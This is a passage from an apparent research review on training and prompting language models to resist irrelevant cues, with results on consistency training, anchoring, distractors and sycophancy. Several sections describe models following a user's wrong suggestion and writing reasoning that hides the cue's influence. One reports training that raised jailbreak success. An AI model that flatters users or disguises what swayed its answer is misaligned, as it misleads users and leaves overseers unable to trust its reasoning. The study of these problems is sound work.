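Blinding removes helpful influences along with harmful ones. When Hong and colleagues added a sentence that pointed to the correct option, four models averaged 78.5 percent accuracy, and blocking the sentence lowered their accuracy to 65.0 percent. Blocking it was still right, because the sentence was about someone else and so was not evidence about the patient. But a filter that removes every opinion from a prompt would also remove a specialist's diagnosis.

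Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found a similar trade-off inside models. They ran a question with and without an irrelevant passage, then copied internal activity from the clean run into the run with the passage. Copying the state from which the model predicts its next word recovered 97.6 percent of the lost accuracy on average, but anyone who has a clean run can already use its answer. Copying the output of the middle layers' attention also worked, but when the passage was helpful, this copying removed 45 to 87 percent of the support the passage had given the correct answer.

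Which information to withhold also depends on the question. Christian and Mazor excluded age from their experiment because they couldn't separate fair uses of it from unfair ones. A military recruiter, for instance, has to apply legal age limits. They also left out the category Native American, partly because some scenarios involved immigration to the United States, where Native Americans can have different legal options.

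Deleting a label may not hide the information either. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied models that favour their own writing when they grade texts. Removing the authors' names doesn't prevent this, because leading models can recognise their own writing. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference, but paraphrasing the whole text could bring it back.

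Some information is irrelevant at one stage of a task and necessary at the next. A model shouldn't be told which roommate is asking when it judges their dispute, but it needs that information to write the reply. A developer can get the verdict from a blinded copy of the model and have an informed copy explain it to the user. The developer then has to make sure the explanation doesn't change the verdict.

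## The case for training

With blinding, someone has to remove the cue from every new prompt. Supporters of training would rather teach the model to ignore the cue, using the answers it gives when the cue is absent. If the model answers a question well when nobody suggests an answer, that response is also what it should write when somebody does. After training on enough of these examples, the model should resist the cue without anyone having to foresee the problem in each prompt.

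Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more general argument for this kind of training. Developers normally score a model's answers one at a time, but a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until someone compares it with the answer the model gives a user who holds a different opinion. Pres and colleagues therefore want developers to train models on how their answers to related prompts fit together. They would combine this with ordinary training, because a model could be perfectly consistent by always choosing option A.

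*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, describes an earlier method, which fine-tunes models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion has nothing to do with the truth. This requires someone to know the correct answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues add in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) that the method doesn't make a model consistent on questions it gets wrong. On those questions, a user's remark could still move the model from one wrong answer to another.

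### Learning from clean answers

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method of Chua and colleagues, doesn't need correct answers. One of their examples is a question about the effects of an oil spill:

1. GPT-3.5 answers the clean prompt. It reasons that oil spills usually reduce the availability of nutrients, and chooses A.
2. The researchers add a cue in favour of B to the question. Before training, this leads GPT-3.5 to argue that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients. They discard that argument and pair the cued prompt with the clean response from step 1.
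3. They fine-tune GPT-3.5 to write the clean response when it sees the cued prompt.

The fine-tuning minimises this loss:

loss = −log P(clean response | cued prompt)

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the clean response despite the cue. It is a sum with one term for each token in the response. If training raises one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, its term falls from 1.61 to 0.22.

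Nobody has to check whether A is correct, which helps when the reasoning is hard to judge. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to questions they couldn't answer. In 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's responses, the cue had produced a coherent but wrong argument, which a human grader might well have rewarded. BCT lowered the share to 15.1 percent.

The training set had 10,000 of these pairs, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer. The cue was always a user's suggestion, but it came in 64 paraphrases and a negated version, and appeared in different places in the prompt. Chua and colleagues also mixed in 10,000 ordinary requests so that the model wouldn't learn to disregard instructions. They trained a control model on the same kind of clean responses, but paired them with clean prompts.

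### How far the training carries

Chua and colleagues tested the model on new questions with the trained cue and eight other biases. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate at which the model chose the cued answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Bias | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
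| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Useless fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer planted in the conversation | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Misleading outcomes of earlier bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two texts | 51 | 48 | 49 |

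BCT cut the influence of the cue used in training by 86 percent. The average influence of the other eight biases fell by 37 percent, from 43 points to 27. Some of that drop came from the extra fine-tuning alone, since the control averaged 38 points. Relative to the control, the reduction was a little under 30 percent.

It is hard to predict from the table which biases BCT will reduce. It worked well against "Are you sure?", which pushes the model away from its first answer but not towards any particular option. It did much less against a written argument, perhaps because the model copies the argument's faulty steps. It had no effect on the bias from the order of two texts. In that case the prompt contains no cue to ignore, and nobody can write a clean version because two texts always have some order.

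When Chua and colleagues trained with a single wording of the cue instead of varied wordings, the average reduction for the other biases was 20 percent rather than 37 percent.

They also checked whether the model had become less sensitive to irrelevant differences in general. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the researchers measured the entropy of the trained model's answers. Entropy is 0 bits when a model gives the same answer to every paraphrase, and 1 bit when its answers split evenly between two options. It was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT, the same as for the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so a lower entropy was possible. After training, the model resisted several kinds of misleading material better, but it did not answer paraphrased questions more consistently.

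### Matching what happens inside the model

BCT trains the words of the answer. Irpan and colleagues tried to act earlier, on the model's processing of the prompt. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer hands on a long list of numbers, the token's activations. A cue changes the activations of the tokens that follow it. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce the same activations with the cue as without it:

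loss = average of ‖activations on cued prompt − activations on clean prompt‖²

For each token at each layer, the method subtracts one list of activations from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. For example, activations of (3, 1) with the cue and (2, 3) without it would give 1 + 4 = 5. The method then averages these sums over all layers and all the tokens it compares. The activations without the cue come from the model before training and stay fixed, so the model can lower the loss only by changing how it processes the cued prompt.

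Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the version containing the user's wrong suggestion. The model then avoided the suggestion 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Copying at a single layer gave only 65 percent, which is why ACT matches activations at every layer.

ACT matches activations only over the longest ending that the clean and cued prompts share. Suppose the clean prompt asks "What is 2 + 2?" and lists two options, and the cued prompt puts "A math expert usually answers (B)" in front. The shared ending includes the question and its options, but the words about the expert have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues restricted the matching this way because the model's behaviour diverged when they tried to match activations at all positions. If the misleading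 text comes last, almost nothing is left to match, and ACT is weaker.

They compared ACT and BCT on five models, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first number in each cell is the percentage of prompts on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on clean prompts:

| Model | Before training | Old answers | BCT | ACT |
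|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less sycophantic, BCT gained about 3 points. ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and the model's accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

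Even a model that ignored the user would sometimes pick the suggested option by mistake, so no model could score 100 percent. Gemma 2 2B gets 39 percent of clean questions wrong. If those mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13 percent of the time without any cue. Its maximum score would then be about 87 percent, close to the 86 percent that copying activations achieved. By the same rough estimate, BCT closed between 30 and 45 percent of the gap between each model's starting score and its maximum. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the 86 percent reduction in GPT-3.5.

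The column for old answers shows the effect of reusing a training set. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the clean responses that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's accuracy dropped by 24 points, and it became more sycophantic. A model trained to reproduce a weaker model's answers also learns the weaker model's mistakes and any habits that its developer has since decided against. BCT avoids this problem by using answers generated by the model being trained.

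The age of the answers may matter less than the quality of the model that wrote them. In related tests on jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals), the old answers for Flash came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and MMLU accuracy was only half a point lower than with BCT.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, instead match the model's attention on the prompts with and without the cue. As a model reads a token, its attention heads determine how much to draw on each earlier token. For each token, a head's weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Attention consistency training compares these distributions on the two prompts using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, and averages the result over heads, layers and shared tokens. A model that has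 learned to distribute its attention the same way on both prompts has less opportunity to be swayed by the cue.

Averaged over five models, attention matching left only 2 percent of the cues' original influence in a held-out test set. ACT left 4 percent, and BCT left 78 percent. But all three did much worse on a separate sycophancy test from Anthropic, where a model without sycophancy would score 50 percent. Attention matching lowered the average score from 90 percent to 84, and ACT lowered it to 80. BCT lowered it the most, to 78, but only because its score for one model, Gemma 3 27B, fell from 92 to 46.

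BCT's poor result on the first test is odd, since it had matched ACT in Irpan and colleagues' experiments and almost eliminated the trained cue's effect on GPT-3.5. Gautam and colleagues used 4,000 training prompts and updated only a small set of added weights, so the details of the training may matter as much as the choice of method. Gupta and colleagues trained two models with BCT, ACT, attention matching and a fourth method on the same data. Every method reduced the effect of the trained cue, but reduced the effects of five other kinds of cue less.

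### The trouble with copying a finished answer

BCT trains the model on a fixed set of responses that it wrote before training began, so the model never gets feedback on what it writes during training when a prompt contains a cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues think this leads models to memorise surface features of their training examples (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, 2026).

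In their method, the model answers the cued prompt itself, and a frozen copy of the original model grades the answer one token at a time. The copy sees the clean prompt, so its grades show how likely each token would have been without the cue:

token score = log P(token | cued prompt) − log P(token | clean prompt)

An answer's score is ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the model in training gives the answer and q is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. One of the prompts asks how inflation affects savings and adds "THE ANSWER IS C". If the model writes "C" with a probability of 0.6 and the copy with a probability of 0.1, the score is ln(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, and training makes "C" less likely. If the model writes "D" with a probability of 0.3 and the copy with a probability of 0.8, the score is −0.98, and training makes "D" more likely.

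Across three models, Han and colleagues' method lowered the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer from 15.4 percent to 8.1 percent, while BCT lowered it to 11.2 percent. Some of the remaining wrong choices are ordinary errors that the models also make without the cue. After subtracting the rate of these errors, Han and colleagues found that their method removed 76 to 85 percent of the cue's influence, compared with 36 to 72 percent for BCT. The test questions were new but had the same format as those in training, so this result provides little evidence about unfamiliar cues.

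The two methods differed more in their side effects. Using BCT to reduce sycophancy lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, by 15 to 35 points on three general tests. The new method kept the scores within about 7 points of their starting values, but it takes more computation because the model has to write new answers throughout training and the copy has to grade them.

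Copying a clean answer has another drawback. The clean answer never mentions the cue, because there was none in the prompt, so a model trained with BCT could learn to stop writing "you suggested B" while still choosing B. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that when a cue did change the model's answer, BCT made the model much less likely to mention the cue, even for kinds of cue that were not in the training data. The control training had no such effect. The model's reasoning would then be less useful for finding out what swayed its answer.

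Their alternative matches only how often the model chooses the cued answer and leaves the wording free. The model answers the clean and the cued prompt 128 times each, and reinforcement learning rewards each response to the cued prompt as follows:

reward = −(cued rate − clean rate) × (T − cued rate)

T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model chooses the cued answer in 40 percent of responses with the cue and 5 percent without it, a difference of 0.35. A response that follows the cue then gets a reward of −0.35 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge, so training doesn't push the model to choose the cued answer less often than it would without the cue.

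Imran and colleagues used two methods, BCT and rate matching, to train Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to resist an argument for a wrong answer. BCT reduced the influence of that cue more. On five other kinds of cue, the methods did equally well with Llama. With gpt-oss-20b, rate matching helped, but BCT made no significant difference on average, mainly because BCT made the model much more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in the conversation. Rate matching also mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention the cue. The questions were so hard that the untrained models got only 11 to 13 percent right, so the results show how cues affect models that are largely guessing.

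Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. But rate matching used 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total, so it needs less data but not less computing time. The method could also work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several versions of a question towards their average. This might suit cases where the order of two texts sways the model, though Imran and colleagues haven't tested it.

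### Making the cue useless

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, take an approach closer to that of Wei and colleagues, because it needs correct answers. They reason that a model follows cues because doing so has earned it rewards in the past, so they train it on examples in which following the cue doesn't increase the reward.

They gave models questions with two options and added a claim such as "90% of people choose X". The claim was right half the time and wrong half the time, so it carried no information about the answer. Apart from a bonus for showing its reasoning in the required format, the model earned these rewards, where a and b are positive numbers:

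| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the correct answer | 1 | −b |
| Cue points to the wrong answer | 1 + a | −a |

The model gets no bonus for agreeing with a correct cue, because that could teach it to agree with every cue. The penalty b discourages the model from opposing every cue.

Although the cue carries no information about the right answer, the rewards can still favor following or opposing it. A model that is guessing earns (1 − a)/2 on average if it follows the cue and (1 + a − b)/2 if it opposes it. These averages are equal only when b = 2a. If b is smaller, a guessing model does better by opposing the cue.

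Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and tested them on other subjects. These are the accuracies, in percent, for Qwen3-4B. The last two columns use cues that were not in the training data, a claim about expert opinion and a piece of irrelevant information:

| Method | Clean prompt | "90%" claim, right | "90%" claim, wrong | Expert claim, wrong | Irrelevant information, wrong |
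|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 | 73.1 | 45.9 |
| Debiasing prompt | 75.4 | 73.4 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 74.2 | 80.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 85.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 13 points on prompts with a wrong "90%" claim and by 7 points on clean prompts, so the model had become better at the questions as well as at resisting the claim. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt is a fairer measure of resistance, and it shrank from 6.9 points to 1.1. The model still did better with a right claim than with none, so it hadn't simply learned to oppose the crowd.

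The gain on irrelevant information appears very large, but the starting figure is doubtful. Wang and colleagues report identical accuracies for the untrained model on two sets of questions, one of them a validation set: 78.8 percent when the information favoured the right answer and 45.9 percent when it favoured the wrong one. Different sets would rarely give identical results, so one pair of figures may be a copying error. The gain on expert claims was small.

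Supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well on this model. But on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it cut accuracy on clean prompts from 84 to 52 percent, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The researchers also read 50 samples of reasoning from each method. After supervised fine-tuning, 89 percent contained statements about thinking independently, but only 12 percent contained a check of the answer. In one, the model wrote that it should not let authority influence its judgement, then chose the answer the authority recommended without doing any physics. After reinforcement learning, 91 percent contained a check.

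The even split between right and wrong claims was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on wrong claims, its answers stayed the same in 84 percent of cases after a wrong claim, up from 64 percent. But after a right claim, they stayed the same in only 71 percent of cases, down from 90 percent, because the model had learned that the crowd is always wrong. Chua and colleagues pointed their cues at random options to avoid this problem.

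### What training costs

All these methods change the model's weights, so someone who can only write prompts can't use them. Anyone with enough computing power can change the weights of an open-weight model, and most of these experiments used such models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen. If the weights aren't public, only the model's owner and any customers it allows to fine-tune it can change them. Chua and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. ACT and attention matching also need access to the model's internal activations, which such services don't normally offer.

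The loss of other abilities ranges from negligible to severe. BCT lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean prompts from 62.9 to 61.5 percent, and the control training lowered it slightly more. A model may also learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues included tasks in which the model is supposed to repeat a user's mistake, and accuracy on these fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent. Most of these experiments didn't test whether a trained model still uses correct cues.

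Consistency training also relies on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models that didn't. They fine-tuned models to be sycophantic about arithmetic, so that a model might confirm a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. Depending on the method, sycophancy decreased in only 12 to 42 percent of runs. These models were deliberately damaged, and five of the seven methods don't use pairs of clean and cued prompts, but the result is still a reason to check a model's clean answers before training on them.

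Training also requires developers to foresee some of the problem, because they have to choose which cues to train on. They make that choice for kinds of prompt rather than for every prompt, and models may not improve on the kinds they leave out. Neither BCT nor the method of Wang and colleagues made models less sensitive to the order of options or texts. Nearly all of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with an explicit cue, and none of these experiments tested numerical anchors. Huang and colleagues tried fine-tuning on anchors, but it had little effect.

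Training a model to fix one problem can even make another worse. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B's replies calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. It worked, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49 to 87 percent. They suggest that the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should refuse.

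## The case that stronger models outgrow the problem

Developers wouldn't need special prompts or training if stronger models ignored irrelevant context by themselves. People who expect this think models are swayed because they are too weak. A weak model can't identify which facts a problem needs, and when it hasn't learned an answer, it uses whatever number is in the prompt. A model that has learned how many fjords Norway has doesn't need a wrong figure from the prompt, and one that reasons before answering can check whether each sentence is relevant.

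In 2023, irrelevant details in the arithmetic problems of Shi and colleagues often misled Codex. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, kept high accuracy on the same problems even when they reasoned at length. This fits the view that stronger models outgrow the problem, but those irrelevant details are fairly easy to spot, and later tests use details that look more like part of the question.

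### Five small kiwis

The best known of these tests is GSM-NoOp, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

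Every model did much worse on such problems. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell by more than 65 percent, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also declined significantly. Newer models lost more accuracy than older ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models were outgrowing the problem. However, a model that starts with a higher score can also fall further.

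Worked examples did little to help. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, to show the steps needed. Accuracy stayed about the same for most models, but a few weaker ones improved a lot. Using eight examples of other problems that did contain irrelevant clauses made no difference to Llama3-8B's accuracy and slightly lowered Phi-3's. They concluded that instead of reasoning, models were matching patterns from their training problems, which contain only necessary information.

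It is unclear whether the strongest models still make this mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, and there seems to be no published score on it for a leading 2026 model. Qu and Gomes had to rebuild the test for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three irrelevant clauses for each type of problem, and a person chose one. Qu and Gomes then studied where errors arise in Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model.

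They describe four stages in the model's processing: reducing the story to relations between quantities, planning the operations, filling in the numbers and calculating. To find the stage that fails, they wrote control problems in which the extra clause had the same number but was clearly only descriptive. They took cases where Llama solved the control but failed with the distractor, then copied its internal activity on the control's text into the failed run. Copying at any of the first 22 of 80 layers fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, copying restored only a tenth of it. The mistake therefore arises between these layers, where the model plans its operations.

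Qu and Gomes also found 134 attention heads in those layers that worked against using the distractor. Doubling the heads' output let the model solve 51 percent of the problems it had failed, compared with 19 percent when they did the same to random heads elsewhere. Switching the 134 heads off cut accuracy on ordinary problems from 100 to 47 percent. This suggests that resisting a distractor is part of planning a solution, not a separate skill. If so, models that plan better should also make fewer of these mistakes, but Qu and Gomes didn't test that prediction by comparing weaker and stronger models.

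### Random numbers and reliable sources

Unlike a word problem, which contains everything the model needs, an estimate depends on what the model knows. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. Jhang tested newer models in a November 2026 study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection. The study used 50 questions, and each anchor came from either a random-number generator or a supposedly reliable source.

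The table shows the log anchoring index for each kind of anchor, with 95 percent intervals. The second column shows how often the model answered correctly in a small trial run without anchors.

| Model | Answers known (%) | Random number | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80 | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
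| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40 | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 15 | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The GPT, Claude and Gemini models barely responded to random numbers on average, and the narrow intervals make a large average effect unlikely. This is the best evidence that strong models outgrow anchoring. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet also responded to the reliable source, so they weren't ignoring every number.

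The models' ability to answer the questions correctly probably explains much of their resistance to random numbers, but not how they treated the source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini with high reasoning could answer the same number of questions correctly in the trial, yet only GPT-6.1 Sol moved towards the source. If it had kept its correct answers, 80 percent of the total, and copied the source on the rest, its index would have been about 0.20. It was 0.43, so GPT-6.1 Sol probably moved away from some correct answers towards a source that was always wrong by a factor of 1.5.

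The interval around Qwen3-8B's index of 0.946 for random numbers is too wide to show that the model copied them almost completely. The high anchor was only 2.25 times the low one, and each estimate came from a single answer. If Qwen's two guesses about an unfamiliar quantity differed tenfold by chance, the index for that question would be ln 10 / ln 2.25, or 2.8. A few wild guesses can therefore produce a high average. Qwen's negative index for the reliable source also suggests noise, since it would otherwise mean that Qwen copied random numbers and moved away from trustworthy ones. The low index for gpt-oss-120b is just as uncertain, so it doesn't show resistance to the anchors.

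Only the random-number results for Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b were preregistered tests of anchoring, and neither showed a significant effect. The other results are descriptive. Jhang removed GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini from the preregistered anchoring tests because they answered too many questions correctly in the trial, and included Qwen only for comparison.

Jhang also tried asking models for five weighted estimates and averaging them. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 percent chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which average 1.925 percent. The method lowered Qwen's index for random anchors from 0.946 to 0.338 and raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. Both changes are descriptive, and their intervals include zero. The only preregistered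 test of the method on random anchors, with Sonnet, found no significant change.

An experiment by Jhang also suggests that models can ignore irrelevant context. Jhang gave models everyday decisions in which one option was labeled the status quo or preselected as the default, and told them that this option had been picked at random. None of the preregistered tests found an effect, while advice from someone who had reviewed the case shifted the models' probabilities by 50 to 72 points. But Qwen3-8B also showed little average response to the random labels, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate strong models from weak ones.

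### Setting a known outcome aside

Jhang's hindsight test asks models to ignore something they have just learned. It uses 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes. The model first estimated how likely an outcome was without knowing what had happened. In separate conversations, it learned the outcome and estimated what it would have predicted, either with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside and use only the situation. The figures below are in percentage points:

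| Model | With instruction, compared with not knowing the outcome | Increase without the instruction | Status of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | 3.9 | preregistered |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | −4.0 | 0.9 | preregistered |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −1.9 | 11.0 | descriptive |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | 48.3 | descriptive |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 49.6 | descriptive |
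| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | 54.1 | descriptive |

Jhang had predicted that estimates would stay too high even with the instruction. In Jhang's test, however, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and both versions of Gemini all gave slightly lower estimates with the instruction than when they didn't know the outcome. The models may have overcorrected, but the retrospective wording could also have lowered the estimates.

The instruction made a small difference in both preregistered tests, but the descriptive differences are much larger. Without the instruction, estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and the far smaller Qwen3-8B were both about 46 points too high. The instruction removed the whole increase, which counts against the view that strong models need no special prompts.

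GPT-6.1 Sol may have interpreted the question differently. When it was given the outcome and then asked the original question again, it answered 100 percent, which is correct for something that has happened. It may have interpreted the retrospective question the same way until the instruction ruled that out. Sonnet and Gemini with high reasoning gave only about 75 percent in the same situation. They also shifted least without the instruction, so some of their apparent resistance to hindsight may come from making too little use of the outcome they were given.

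### More reasoning, the same anchor

If reasoning protects a model from anchors, more of it should help. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026), Obada Kraishan tested this on seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, using 30 questions about business decisions, five for each of six biases. Kraishan compared models that reason with versions that don't, and varied the limit on reasoning from 0 to 8,192 tokens.

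The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the anchoring score measures how far the anchor moved them:

score = (average option with anchor − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

A positive score means the answer moved towards the anchor. The average was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale. All seven models showed anchoring, and it was the only one of the six biases that ran in the same direction as in people for every model. More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring. Across all six biases, the reasoning models were no less biased than the comparison models.

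A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions. The average change was −0.015, less than a tenth of the original effect, and with so few questions it just missed statistical significance (p = .057). That is too little evidence to recommend the instruction, though trying it takes almost no effort.

The test of reasoning was also limited, because the models often didn't use all the tokens they were allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model used between about 1,100 and 1,600 regardless of the limit. So the results don't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning, or from reasoning by stronger models.

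They also don't contradict Jhang's results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Jhang asked factual questions, many of which those models could already answer, while a business decision has no answer to recall. Bose found a similar contrast in one model, which ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions but copied them when asked about invented quantities.

### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

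Longer reasoning can also give a model more time to find a use for irrelevant material. Gema and colleagues showed this with questions that are trivial without a distractor. They told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five distractors, and then asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always 2. The distractors were either numerical statements, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code.

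Claude Opus 4 correctly answered nearly all of the questions with numerical distractors when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with longer reasoning. When the distractors were Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with numerical distractors. With code distractors, its accuracy started lower but improved with longer reasoning.

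DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70 to 30 percent with five numerical distractors, but that drop is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. A confused model may write more, so confusion could have caused the extra length. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, DeepSeek-R1 showed no such drop. The result for Opus 4 is more convincing because its accuracy fell under both methods. Lee and colleagues also found that longer answers were less accurate when distractors were present, but they too compared answers by their natural length.

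The written reasoning suggests how this happens. Models often noticed the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. That habit helps when a problem contains a subtle clue, but these problems had none.

OpenAI's o3 had a different weakness. It often treated a trivial counting question as a difficult problem when Gema and colleagues worded it like a famous paradox. When they controlled the reasoning budget, adding distractors improved o3's accuracy, perhaps because the question looked less like the paradox. A model can therefore resist stray facts and still be swayed by irrelevant features of the wording.

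### Reasoning about a user's suggestion

Reasoning has a better record against sycophancy. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models about 3,000 questions with correct answers and added a wrong suggestion from either the user or a Stanford professor. The table shows how often the models followed it on questions they had answered correctly without a suggestion:

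| Model | User, direct answer (%) | User, with reasoning (%) | Professor, direct answer (%) | Professor, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

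Reasoning helped five of the models, some a great deal, but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic with both kinds of suggestion. The professor's suggestion usually had a stronger effect than the user's. Every model followed suggestions more often on questions it had originally got wrong, except GPT-3.5 when it reasoned about the professor's suggestion. This fits the idea that knowing the answer protects a model from being swayed.

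When a model still follows the suggestion, its reasoning can make the answer look independent of it. Feng and colleagues found that in three small open-weight models, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched to the suggested one at the end. Less often, the model invented a fact or made a calculation error that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a correct answer, it tended to list only the advantages of the suggested option. The length, grammar and tone were much the same as in reasoning without a suggestion, so a reader would have little reason to suspect the influence.

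All six models are old, and newer ones don't follow a simple trend either. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's contradictory answer far more often than Claude Opus 5 did, so a model's generation alone doesn't explain how sycophantic it is.

### What greater ability explains

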